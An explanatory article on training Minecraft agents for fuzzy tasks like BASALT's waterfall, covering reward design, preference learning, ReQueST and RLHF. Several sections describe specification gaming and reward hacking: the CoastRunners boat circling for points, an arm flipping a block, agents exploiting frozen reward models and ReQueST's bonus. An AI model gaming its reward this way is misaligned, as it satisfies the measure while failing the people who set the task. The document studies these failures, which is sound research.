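# Minecraft Agents and Reward Learning for Fuzzy Tasks

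## Why some Minecraft tasks have no usable reward function

Minecraft is a three-dimensional video game in which players dig up materials, craft tools from them and build whatever they like. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers used it to study learning from human feedback, which means training an agent (a program that acts in an environment) on information from people about what they want. This can be a recording of a person doing the task or a judgment of which of two attempts went better. The studies concentrated on fuzzy tasks, which people can describe and judge but for which a reliable scoring program is hard to write. One such task was to build a beautiful waterfall and photograph it.

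Much of the evidence comes from two public contests called BASALT, held in 2021 and 2022. The rest comes mainly from OpenAI's Video PreTraining experiments, in which a network learned to play from online video, and from a dataset of human judgments that the BASALT organizers released in 2023. All of this work responds to a weakness in reinforcement learning, a standard way to train game-playing agents. Collecting wood is a simple task that shows how the method works.

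### Learning to chop down a tree

The agents in the contests play through MineRL, a software package that connects a program to the game. In the 2021 version, according to MineRL's *General Information*, the agent received a 64 by 64 pixel color image from the player's viewpoint and a count of items it carried. Twenty times a second, it chose which buttons to hold (forward, jump, attack, use and so on) and how far to turn the camera. The current edition of *General Information* describes a stricter interface, with a larger image of 640 by 360 pixels but no separate item counts. In this version, the agent also has to craft its tools by moving a mouse pointer through the game's menus (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023, *BEDD*). Neither version gives the agent a map or a list of the blocks around it.

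Suppose an agent with an axe is in a forest and has to collect wood. Its policy, the part that chooses the next action based on what the agent has observed, is close to random at the start of training. A reward function is a program that scores what the agent does, in this case giving 1 point for each log. In reinforcement learning, the agent plays many episodes, and the training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to make actions that tend to lead to points more likely.

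*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard formal version, a Markov decision process. It has five parts: the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward function that assigns a number to each state, and a fixed number of steps. A policy gives the probability of taking each action, based on the current step and state. The optimal policy has the highest expected sum of rewards. The definition does not cover where the reward function comes from.

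An agent cannot learn from a success that it never reaches by its own actions, which is called the exploration problem. To collect a log in Minecraft, an agent has to walk up to a trunk, aim at it and hold down the attack button until the block breaks, and an agent that presses buttons at random rarely does all of this in order. Guss, Codel and colleagues measured the problem's effect on tree chopping in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019). Human players collected the full 64 logs. A deep Q-network, a common reinforcement learning method, averaged 3.7 over its best 100 consecutive episodes, and random button-pressing averaged 3.8. Guss and colleagues suspected that long delays between an action and its result caused much of the difficulty. For instance, an agent that swims into deep water goes on acting for a long time before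 it drowns, and training has to work out which of those actions was the mistake.

Behavioral cloning avoids this problem by learning without reward. It trains a network on recordings of human play to predict the action the person took in each situation, then uses those predictions as the policy. On tree chopping, this averaged 43.9 logs, but results varied widely between episodes, with a standard deviation of 31. The recordings include successes that the agent would rarely have found by chance. But because they have no score, a cloned policy that drifts into an unfamiliar situation gets no signal that anything has gone wrong.

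### A diamond is easy to check and hard to reach

From 2019 to 2021, the MineRL Diamond contests set a much longer task that also begins with wood. The agent started with nothing at a random spot in a newly generated world and had 18,000 steps, or 15 minutes, to obtain a diamond. It had to turn logs into planks and sticks, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a furnace and a stone pickaxe, use these to get iron and make an iron pickaxe, and then mine the diamond. A program can check each step by reading the inventory. The organizers' reward function gave 1 point for a log, 8 for a wooden pickaxe, 64 for iron ore, 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for the diamond.

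Even this reward took some care. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues explain in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (2022) that the rewards rise steeply so that an agent close to a diamond outscores one that reliably collects early items. Each item also gives a reward only once per episode. MineRL offers a "dense" version for training that gives the reward every time, so an agent might keep putting down a cobblestone and mining it again for another 16 points until the episode ended. But under the once-only rule, the agent gets no reward for logs after the first, even though it needs several. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) describes a compromise that rewards each item until the agent has as many as it needs.

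Exploration was the real obstacle to finding a diamond. Guss and colleagues called it "practically impossible" to find one by naive random exploration, and for two years no contestant's agent did. Crafting a wooden pickaxe, for example, is hard to learn because the agent must make a crafting table, place it, face it and then choose the right craft action. It needs to do this only once per episode, so it gets very few examples to learn from. A programmer can handle the final crafting step with a single if-then statement.

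The main track of the contest banned such scripting because the organizers wanted general methods that learn from little experience. They capped training at eight million steps, roughly 450 full episodes, and supplied recordings of human play to compensate. The best entry in 2021 averaged 77 points. By comparison, an agent that reached a furnace and a stone pickaxe every time would have scored 99. A separate beginners' track that year lifted the restrictions. One team in that track, WinOrGoHome, designed 20 useful actions by hand, wrote a more elaborate reward and trained on 625 million frames. Its agent found a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes. Another team, X3, scripted everything except the tree chopping and found a diamond in about a tenth of its runs.

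### A waterfall is easy to make and hard to check

The waterfall task is physically simple. The agent starts in steep hills with a bucket of water, 20 blocks of cobblestone, a pickaxe, a shovel and a snowball. It must make a beautiful waterfall, move to a good viewpoint, aim the camera and throw the snowball, which represents taking a picture and ends the episode. Human players took 84 seconds on average in the recordings that Milani and colleagues collected. However, no exact rule defines success, and such a rule is hard to write.

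A program could compute a reward for the waterfall task from the agent's inventory. When the agent pours out its water, the number of full buckets drops from one to zero, and the program can give a point for that. Training will favor the quickest way to get the point, which is to empty the bucket on the spot and throw the snowball to end the episode. The agent then gets the full reward for a sheet of water on the ground. If the program gives a point every time the agent empties the bucket, the agent can scoop the water up and pour it out again until time runs out.

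So the designer instead scores the final photograph by its share of watery blue pixels. A tall waterfall then scores higher than a puddle, but a lake scores higher still, and the agent can get the highest score by placing the camera just under the lake's surface, without building anything. Clear sky may score nearly as well, depending on how the program defines blue.

A designer with access to the game's internal data, which the BASALT rules forbid, could award points for each block the water falls, as long as the water is in view of the camera. An agent could then earn points by digging a narrow shaft straight down, pouring the water in and photographing the hole from above. The designer could add a rule that the water must fall through open air, then a minimum distance for the camera, then a rule about the background. Each rule would close one loophole, but the reward function still wouldn't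 measure beauty.

These three rewards are thought experiments, but the BASALT evaluations also show that a measurable sign of success can differ from success at the task. In the 2022 contest, a team called GoUp entered an agent that made waterfalls about as often as human players did. Milani and colleagues report that human judges found it much weaker at choosing a location and taking a good picture. A yes-or-no check for a waterfall would not have measured this difference. Milani and colleagues also counted right mouse clicks as a rough sign of how many blocks a player had placed. They warn against training on such counts, which "can be easily exploited" by an agent that clicks without placing blocks.

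### The CoastRunners boat race

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato et al., 2020) defines its title term as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one case that closely resembles the waterfall, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. A better specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the block to line up with the blue one, but it is easy to leave out a condition like these.

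The best-known case comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that a reinforcement learning agent trained on those points found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although the agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

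Krakovna and colleagues describe the boat's points as a shaping reward, which is an extra reward for steps toward a goal, but OpenAI says they were the game's ordinary score. OpenAI's account is more worrying, because it means the failure could occur without anyone writing a careless reward. The researchers used an existing score and assumed that earning points went along with racing. Krakovna and colleagues add that better training can make the problem worse, since a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

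### The reward function as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute such failures to training agents as if the reward function defined good behavior everywhere, including in situations the designer never considered. They propose that agents instead treat the reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the settings the designer had in mind.

In one example, a robot must reach a target across dirt and grass. Its designer, Alice, rewards speed and penalizes grass. She never thinks of lava, because her training maps have none. If the robot later meets lava and follows her reward function literally, it may go straight across. But a reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behavior on the training maps, so her choice is not evidence that lava is safe.

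The formal version assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in training:

P(written reward | true reward, training world) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the average true reward an agent would earn by following the written reward in the training world, and β measures the designer's competence. Bayes' rule inverts the formula to give the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one. The robot samples likely true rewards and chooses the route that does best under the worst of them. In small grid worlds with lava on 5 percent of the test map, this robot avoided lava that a robot following the written reward literally drove into. It did noticeably worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had learned only the familiar terrains and could mistake lava for the target. A robot this cautious would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as an unexpected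 pot of gold.

If the designer of the waterfall task had only lake-free maps in mind, rewarding "many blue pixels" and rewarding "a beautiful waterfall" may have led to the same behavior on those maps. By this argument, an agent that finds a lake should be unsure which one the designer meant. But this uncertainty is not enough to produce a good picture, because the method works only if its candidate rewards include a fair approximation of the true reward, and nobody has a formula for scenic beauty.

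Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore wanted to give people more ways to tell an agent what they want, such as demonstrations and comparisons between attempts, alongside reward functions. Some later work keeps the written reward but limits how far the agent may optimize it. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, trains agents to increase the reward while staying close to a reference set of behavior.

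### Why the test needed an open world

A fair test of these methods needs a setting where an agent can do well only by learning what people want. Many standard benchmarks don't require this. In the Atari game Pong, a player either returns the ball or loses, so the goal is more or less clear from the game itself. Shah and colleagues cite experiments in which agents with no reward, only a drive toward novelty, scored highly on Atari games because wrong moves ended the game. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent whose reward never changed still reached about a third of expert performance, because just staying upright earns points.

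Minecraft is an open-world game that generates a new landscape for each world, lets players alter its blocks and does not prescribe what they should do. Guss and colleagues count 371 distinct items and estimate that one player would need several hundred hours to work through them all. The game carries on whether an agent with a bucket of water floods a village, waters a field or wanders about until the time runs out, so an agent can stay alive without ever making a scenic waterfall.

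BASALT ran on the same software as the Diamond contests but gave the agents no reward function. Contestants could use almost any method and any kind of human feedback, and people judged the results. Shah, the lead organizer, explained in his newsletter that the judges had to be human because any automatic test of success could itself serve as a reward function, and the tasks would then no longer be fuzzy.

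In the comments on *BASALT*, the benchmark's announcement on the forum LessWrong, one reader questioned whether the tasks were hard enough. The reader could imagine solving the waterfall task without any machine learning, given a great deal of work, and doubted that such a solution would carry over to harder tasks. An organizer replied that the team had considered hand-written solutions in advance and had dropped a couple of candidate tasks for that reason. Contestants could write rewards and rules by hand, but had to compute them from what the agent could observe, because a machine in the real world cannot look up the state of its surroundings either. The organizer was confident that hand-written rewards would not solve the tasks, but less confident about scripted behavior. The results of the first contest were consistent with both views. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition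 on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the winning team, KAIROS, scripted parts of its agent and trained others on human data. None of the top three teams relied on a hand-written reward function.

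## Experiments with learned rewards outside Minecraft

A person who cannot define a beautiful waterfall can still pick the better of two. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) turned choices like this into a reward that an agent can train on. The method needs no score from the environment, which made it an obvious candidate for BASALT, where the team NotYourRL tried it in 2021. Most of the evidence for it came from other settings, first simulated robots and Atari games, then language models. Two studies from 2022 tested related methods in 3D worlds that look more like Minecraft.

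### Learning a reward from comparisons

Training starts with a policy that acts at random. The software cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's play and shows them to a person in pairs. The person picks the better clip, calls the pair a tie, or answers "can't tell". The software discards the "can't tell" pairs. From the remaining answers, a neural network called the reward model learns to score each moment of play so that the clips people preferred get higher totals. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy to raise these scores, as if they came from the game itself. People compare new clips from the improved policy, and the cycle repeats until training ends. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people compared 500 pairs of clips of random play at the start, then made comparisons less and less often as training went on. Overall, they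 judged less than 1 percent of the agent's play.

The reward model learns through a formula that links its numbers to the person's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

R_A is the sum of the predicted rewards over all steps of clip A, and R_B is the same sum for clip B. This formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to estimate scores from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, using the gap between two players' ratings to calculate the chance that one beats the other.

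Suppose the game is Enduro, a car race, and each clip lasts 25 steps. In clip A the car drives along an empty road, and in clip B it overtakes a rival. Early in training, the reward model gives each step of A a reward of 0.08 and each step of B a reward of 0.04, so the totals are 2.0 and 1.0. The formula then gives a 73 percent chance that a person will prefer A:

exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73

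The person picks B. Training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice, so the penalty is −ln(0.27), or 1.31. If the person had picked A, the penalty would have been 0.31. To reduce the penalty, the training algorithm raises the predicted rewards in B and lowers those in A. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave to the option the person didn't pick, so the unexpected choice of B changes the network almost three times as much as a choice of A would have.

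Adding 5 to both totals would leave the probability at 0.73. Comparisons therefore don't determine the absolute level of the reward, and the software rescales the model's output before the policy trains on it. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the 73 percent above to 71. Without this allowance, a single careless click on an obvious pair could distort the model badly. The team trained several reward models at once, averaged them, and mostly asked about pairs on which the models disagreed, although in some tasks choosing pairs this way did worse than choosing them at random.

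*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* used comparisons between clips instead of numerical scores because people gave more consistent answers when comparing. It also tested scores with a simulated judge, training reward models on each clip's exact true score. On the robot tasks, this worked much less well than training on comparisons, probably because the scores varied so much in size. On Atari, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

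### Results on robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues first used tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure the result. On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forward, agents trained with 700 human comparisons between clips came close to the performance of agents trained on the true score. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge, which always preferred the clip with the higher true score, they did slightly better than agents trained on that score. The learned reward may have been easier to learn from because it assigned reward to behavior that usually comes just before success.

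The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. With the simulated judge, agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but never caught up on Space Invaders and Breakout. Training on human answers often worked about as well as training on 40 percent fewer simulated ones. On Q\*bert, agents trained on human feedback could not get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, agents trained on human feedback beat the same algorithm trained on the real score. Random driving rarely passes another car, so the score gives the agent little to learn from, but people gave credit for catching up to other cars.

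The contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labor at the US minimum wage, compared with roughly $25 for a day of computing, which meant human feedback had become cheap enough to train a modern agent.

The contractors, however, had specific rules for comparing clips, which people judging waterfalls in Minecraft don't have. For the hopping robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's center moved farther to the right, and to settle near-ties by its height. For Pong, they were told to reward knocking the ball past the opponent. These rules are close to the hidden scores, so the experiments show that people can use comparisons to teach an agent a known goal, which is easier than teaching it a taste that nobody has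 put into words.

The same study trained agents on three behaviors that had no score. The hopping robot learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Another robot learned to run on one leg after 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars after about 1,300. These behaviors are closer to BASALT's tasks, because the researchers could recognize a good backflip but had no obvious way to score one. However, the researchers gave the feedback themselves and offered videos as evidence, with no independent judges. A backflip is also short enough for one clip to show all of it.

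When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the results were poor, because the reward model had been trained only on clumsy play and captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept up the same rally indefinitely.

### Demonstrations and frozen reward models

Comparisons do not solve the exploration problem, because if a random policy never does anything interesting, people can only choose between dull clips. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore trained the agent to imitate an expert before the comparisons began. The expert was a game tester who recorded between three and nine episodes of each of nine games. In some runs, the software also created comparisons by pairing clips of the expert with clips of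 the agent's early play and marking the expert's as better. The longest runs used 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of labeling, though in most runs a program with access to the true score again did the judging.

Three of the games were chosen because they are hard to explore. On two of them, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent made no progress from comparisons alone. Adding demonstrations to the automatic comparisons got it started on Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored about 3,000. An agent with the same demonstrations and the real score reached 4,640, while the tester who had provided the demonstrations averaged 33,220. On Enduro, the agent outscored the tester, with about 1,200 points against 641. Ibarz and colleagues say in their summary that combining demonstrations and comparisons beat imitation alone in seven of nine games, but they name only Private Eye as an exception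 in their detailed results.

Replacing the simulated judge with people made the results clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. People made mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of their answers, which seriously hurt the results only in Montezuma's Revenge. They also wanted something different from the game's score. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked clips down when the character died, which doesn't lower the score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let a ball go to get an easy hit on the restart. A fuzzy task would have no official score, so people's judgments would be the standard. The passive agent would still be a poor result by that standard, because the people who marked down deaths weren't asking for a character that hardly moves.

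Ibarz and colleagues then took reward models from successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes that raised their reward from the model while their true score collapsed. This is specification gaming, as in the CoastRunners boat race, but with a learned reward instead of a written one. One cause was that the models matched the true score closely over intervals of 1,000 steps but only loosely over intervals of 25, which allowed exploits in games where an agent could benefit from a badly timed reward.

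Such exploits did not last when people kept labeling during training. Once an agent began to use a loophole often, clips of it reached the labelers, who rated them poorly. For a task like the waterfall, people therefore need to keep judging the agent's behavior as it changes, rather than only collecting a batch of judgments in advance.

Comparisons also give little information about how much two rewards differ. In Ibarz and colleagues' example, a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same answer as one between 10 and 100. The model can learn the difference only if its training data happens to include other pairs that cover the rewards in between. In the submarine game Seaquest, this contributed to agents continuing to shoot enemies and never learning to bring rescued divers to the surface.

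### Why Atari and Hopper made the task easier

Some of the success on Atari may have come from the games themselves rather than the feedback. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents without game scores or human feedback. The agents earned reward only for reaching situations that a second network failed to predict, which encouraged them to look for anything new. The two main versions of this agent outscored random play in 70 and 75 percent of 48 Atari games.

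In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and each brick scores points. As bricks disappear, the pattern on the screen becomes more complicated and harder to predict, so a curious agent keeps hitting them. Losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. It therefore avoids dying, even though Burda and colleagues had removed the signal that marks the end of a game. They suggest that game designers are good at leading players toward the goal by making progress interesting.

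Shah and colleagues based their objection to Atari on this evidence. The objection is sound but easy to overstate. Beating random play takes little skill, and in a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse than random. Montezuma's Revenge is also a counterexample, since Ibarz and colleagues' agents made no progress there without demonstrations. The objection applies best to games like Breakout and Pong, where nearly any reason to keep playing also leads to points.

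Hopper is a problem because an episode ends when the one-legged robot falls. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studies a family of methods that learn a reward from demonstrations. In these methods, a network called a discriminator estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert and not the agent. One common version gives the agent a reward of −log(1 − D) for each step, which is never negative, and zero once the episode is over. If the discriminator has learned nothing and always outputs one half, every step gives a reward of log 2, or about 0.69, so the agent can increase its total reward only by making the episode last longer. An agent trained on this constant reward therefore learns to stay upright, which scores 1,000 points according to Shah and colleagues.

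The same bias does harm on other tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An agent can instead return once from the second state to the first and repeat the expert's first move before going to the goal. With their numbers, this detour earns about 37 percent more reward than the direct route, so the agent learns to delay reaching the goal. If the reward is always negative, an agent learns to end the episode as soon as it can.

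Christiano and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. In their robot tasks, they replaced early endings with a penalty for falling, which the agent had to discover from people's answers. In Atari, they hid the end-of-life signals. The Hopper result therefore does not directly undermine their robot experiments, but it does show that the score can be misleading, since a robot can get 1,000 points on Hopper by standing still. The Atari precaution was not enough, because Burda and colleagues removed the same signals and their agents still made progress.

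Shah also raised the concern in his newsletter that researchers who hide the score from the agent can still look at it themselves when they choose settings such as the learning rate. Their methods may then look better than they would on a task that has no score. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, but the first of the 3D studies shows that researchers did choose settings this way.

### Collecting apples without falling off the edge

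In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) wanted an agent to learn a task without making dangerous mistakes during training. The agent sees a small arena in the first person and has to eat three apples by walking up to them. Two are in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to avoid the edge only by going over it many times.

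The method, called ReQueST, moves these mistakes into a simulation that a network has learned. It took four steps:

1. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena while trying not to fall. From their 15,000 recordings, a network learned to predict what the agent would see next after any action.
2. This network generated 500 short videos of random movement. A contractor drew a curve under each one to show how well the agent was doing at every moment, from −1 near the edge to 1 right beside an apple. The reward model learned from these curves and not from comparisons.
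3. The software searched for imagined videos to which the reward model gave very high or very low rewards, and the contractor drew curves for 200 of these. This exposed loopholes before any agent could use them.
4. In the real arena, the agent imagined 128 possible futures of 100 steps each, picked the one with the highest predicted reward, carried out its first 50 actions and planned again.

The contractors spent 160 hours exploring and only 10 giving feedback. The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average, while an agent that moved at random ate one. A standard agent with access to the true reward ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST cut the number of unsafe events in training by a factor of 3 to 20, and all the remaining ones were mistakes by the contractors. In a second version of the arena, the standard agent's reward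 depended on the distance between two movable blocks. That agent learned to push the blocks apart and largely ignored the apples, while the ReQueST agent still did the task.

Some of the failures resemble problems in designing a reward for the waterfall. The reward model judged one image at a time, so the agent could maximize its reward by standing in front of an apple forever. Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus of 100 points for a high predicted reward that suddenly dropped, which should happen when the agent eats an apple and it vanishes. The agent sometimes walked up to an apple, then repeatedly turned sharply away and looked back, collecting the bonus each time. The researchers also tried simpler feedback, replacing curves with the labels "good", "unsafe" and "neutral". Only about 10 of the 500 random videos showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had almost no examples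 of success, and the agent barely managed to eat one apple.

The researchers chose the reward model's settings by checking how well the resulting agent did in the real arena, and they acknowledged that nobody could do this in a real application. The number of apples eaten is also an exact measure of success. The study is good evidence that human feedback can work from first-person images, but it provides little evidence about tasks in which success is a matter of judgment.

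### Following instructions in a virtual house

The second study came much closer to a fuzzy task. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, used the Playhouse, a simulated house full of toys and furniture. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions in everyday language, such as "take the tissue roll and put it on the bathtub", and the other, the solver, carries out the instructions or answers the questions. People judged the results because no program can reliably check free-form requests like these.

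Behavioral cloning on recordings of pairs of people first gave the agent a policy that could often do what the setter asked. People then played with this agent, and others watched the recordings and marked each moment when the solver made progress or went wrong. They made about 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, roughly 14 per five-minute episode.

Abramson and colleagues used marks because whole episodes were hard to compare. Two recordings could involve different rooms, requests and conversations, and even from the same starting point they soon drift apart. So they applied the Bradley-Terry formula to two moments of one episode. If a person made a positive mark between an earlier and a later moment, the model learned to rate the later one higher, and a negative mark had the opposite effect. The reward for each step was the change in this rating:

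reward at step t = U(t + 1) − U(t)

U is the model's rating of everything that has happened so far, and the agent's reward is the change in U. Picking up the right toy raises U, so the agent is rewarded for it. Over an episode, the rewards add up to the final rating minus the first one, so an agent gains nothing by picking a toy up and dropping it again if the rating falls back by the same amount. To make the rating depend on the instruction, the researchers created a false example in a third of cases, for instance by attaching the wrong instruction to a recording.

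The agent then practiced by reinforcement learning while the software replayed the setter's half of old recordings. It also kept training on human play, which held it close to normal behavior. In live tests, people judged 89 percent of its attempts successful. This is 92 or 93 percent of the human rate (Abramson and colleagues give both figures) and significantly better than imitation alone. On a test of putting one object next to another, the learned reward roughly doubled the success rate. In a tower-building experiment, the researchers repeated the cycle twice, with 55,000 new episodes and then 66,000, and the second agent scored higher than people did.

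Another of their comparisons is directly relevant to the argument for BASALT. They trained some agents on hand-written rewards for six simple skills, including lifting and counting objects. These agents did well on automatic tests of the same skills, but did poorly when people judged them on 162 scenarios taken from real sessions.

The Playhouse agent's advantage over Minecraft contestants lay more in its starting policy than in the length of its tasks. In the live tests, setters gave an average of 3.5 instructions per five-minute episode, or one about every 86 seconds, which is about as long as human players took to make the waterfall. Abramson and colleagues point out that a learned reward is reliable only for behavior similar to what people have judged. Their agent often succeeded or came close, so the judgments covered the behavior it needed to improve. No such policy existed for Minecraft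 in the 2021 contest. An agent that wanders about with a full bucket gives the judges almost nothing to mark, much like the 490 random videos in which no apple was eaten. Teams that tried comparisons in 2022 could at least start from a pretrained model.

DeepMind also had about 900 times as many answers from people as Christiano and colleagues used for an Atari game. And the requests had steps that an onlooker could recognize as progress. For example, if the duck belongs on the bedroom shelf, walking into the bedroom is progress. By contrast, climbing a hill is progress toward a beautiful waterfall only if the view from the top is good, which nobody knows until later. Abramson and colleagues warn that marks for immediate progress could make an agent avoid steps that look like setbacks, even when the goal requires them.

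### Newer sources of judgments

Later work has made feedback easier to collect and more informative. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) revised the ReQueST method and tested it with real users on a car-racing game. A person drives inside the learned simulation for a few minutes and may crash as often as they like. This replaces a compute-heavy software search for informative videos. People then compare clips from these drives and give a reason for each choice.

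The reason changes what the reward model learns. In one version, the training target is 0.75 for an ordinary preference and 1 for a preference based on safety. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model meets a target of 0.75 when the total rewards of the two clips differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. It can never quite reach a target of 1, so training keeps pushing the unsafe clip's total further below the other's. This partly fixes the weakness Ibarz and colleagues described, that a choice doesn't show how much better one clip is. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that safety reasons could make the resulting agent markedly safer, though it sometimes performed worse, and that comparisons worked much better than other kinds of feedback in their simulation.

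A larger change is that a model may now replace the human judge. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods in which language models write reward functions or choose between two attempts. Models that handle both images and text can also measure how well a scene matches a written description of the task. A contestant in 2021 would have had to pay people for 100,000 opinions on waterfalls, which a model can now supply for the price of computing. Somebody still has to check the model's judgments against those of people, and an agent can exploit the model's errors just as it exploits those of a reward model.

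### The same method on language models

Learning from comparisons had its greatest success with text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) first trained a language model to imitate human-written summaries, then improved it using comparisons between summaries. Shah and colleagues cited this as evidence that the approach could work on fuzzy tasks, since no formula defines a good summary. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) extended the method to a wide range of requests and produced InstructGPT. Both used the loop that Christiano and colleagues built for robots, with pieces of text in place of clips, but conditions were much more favorable than in Minecraft.

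| Setting | Starting model | Length of an episode | Judging one sample | Generating a sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, Christiano and colleagues | Random policy | A continuous game, cut into clips of about 1.7 seconds | 3 to 5 seconds per pair | A fast, cheap simulator |
| Apple arena, Rahtz and colleagues | No policy, only a learned simulation | Up to 900 steps, about 15 seconds | About 90 seconds per curve | Cheap to imagine, after 160 hours of human exploration |
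| Playhouse, Abramson and colleagues | Policy cloned from human play | 5 minutes, with several requests | About 14 marks per episode | Five minutes with a human partner, or a replay |
| Waterfall, BASALT 2021 | Recordings of people, but no pretrained policy | 84 seconds for a person, about 1,700 actions | Watching two whole attempts | A full run of the game in a new world |
| Summaries and instructions | Language model that already writes fluently | One piece of text | Reading two answers | Running the model twice on the same request |

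The starting model probably matters most. A pretrained language model already writes passable summaries, so people can compare even the first ones on quality. With two early waterfall agents, people often have to decide which failure is less bad. Training can make summaries clearer or more accurate with a moderate change to the model. An agent that starts by pressing random buttons has to learn to walk, aim and pour before it can make a waterfall, and judgments about beauty don't teach it those skills.

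The time needed to judge attempts is also a difficulty. A 1.7-second clip can show a car overtaking another, but it covers only about a fiftieth of a typical human attempt at the waterfall, and most such clips would show somebody walking uphill. To judge the result, a person has to see the finished waterfall and the picture. Watching two 84-second attempts at normal speed takes nearly three minutes, so the 5,500 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues collected for one Atari game would take about 257 hours at that length. Judges who skipped ahead or looked only at the final image would miss an agent that wrecked a village on its way.

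Text also makes fair comparisons easy to set up. Abramson and colleagues note that a researcher can give a language model the same passage twice and compare the two summaries. A Minecraft researcher can start two attempts in the same world, but a few seconds later one agent may be on a cliff and the other in a lake. The person comparing them then has to decide whether the better picture came from better choices or a luckier view, and the reward model gets the same one-word answer in either case.

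## How the BASALT competition set and judged its tasks

BASALT, short for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, also relied on people choosing the better of two attempts. The organizers used these choices to rank finished agents and let each team decide how to train its own. Both contests were part of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The teams and judges read the same short English description of each of the four tasks. Teams had to submit an agent for every task.

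### The four tasks

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reprints the instructions from the 2022 contest. The table below adds the average time human players took in the BEDD recordings by Milani and colleagues. Its last two columns count the questions on the judges' form, excluding the question of which player was better overall.

| Task | Start | Time limit | Average human time | Yes-or-no questions | Comparative questions |
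|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | A plain | 3 minutes | 60 seconds | 1 | 7 |
| MakeWaterfall | Steep hills, with water and tools | 5 minutes | 84 seconds | 2 | 4 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | A village, with fences, gates and animal food | 5 minutes | 119 seconds | 6 | 4 |
| BuildVillageHouse | A village, with building materials | 12 minutes | 391 seconds | 1 | 7 |

In FindCave, the agent has to find a cave and end the episode once it is inside. Agents ended the episode by throwing a snowball in 2021 and by pressing the Escape key in 2022. The instructions forbid digging down from the surface, which would let an agent skip the search. People recognize a cave at once, but a program that sees only the screen needs a definition. If it looks for darkness or stone overhead, it may mistake nightfall or a rocky overhang for a cave. The agent also has to notice that it has succeeded and stop.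 In 67 of the BEDD recordings, even the human player found a cave, explored it and went to look for others without ending the episode.

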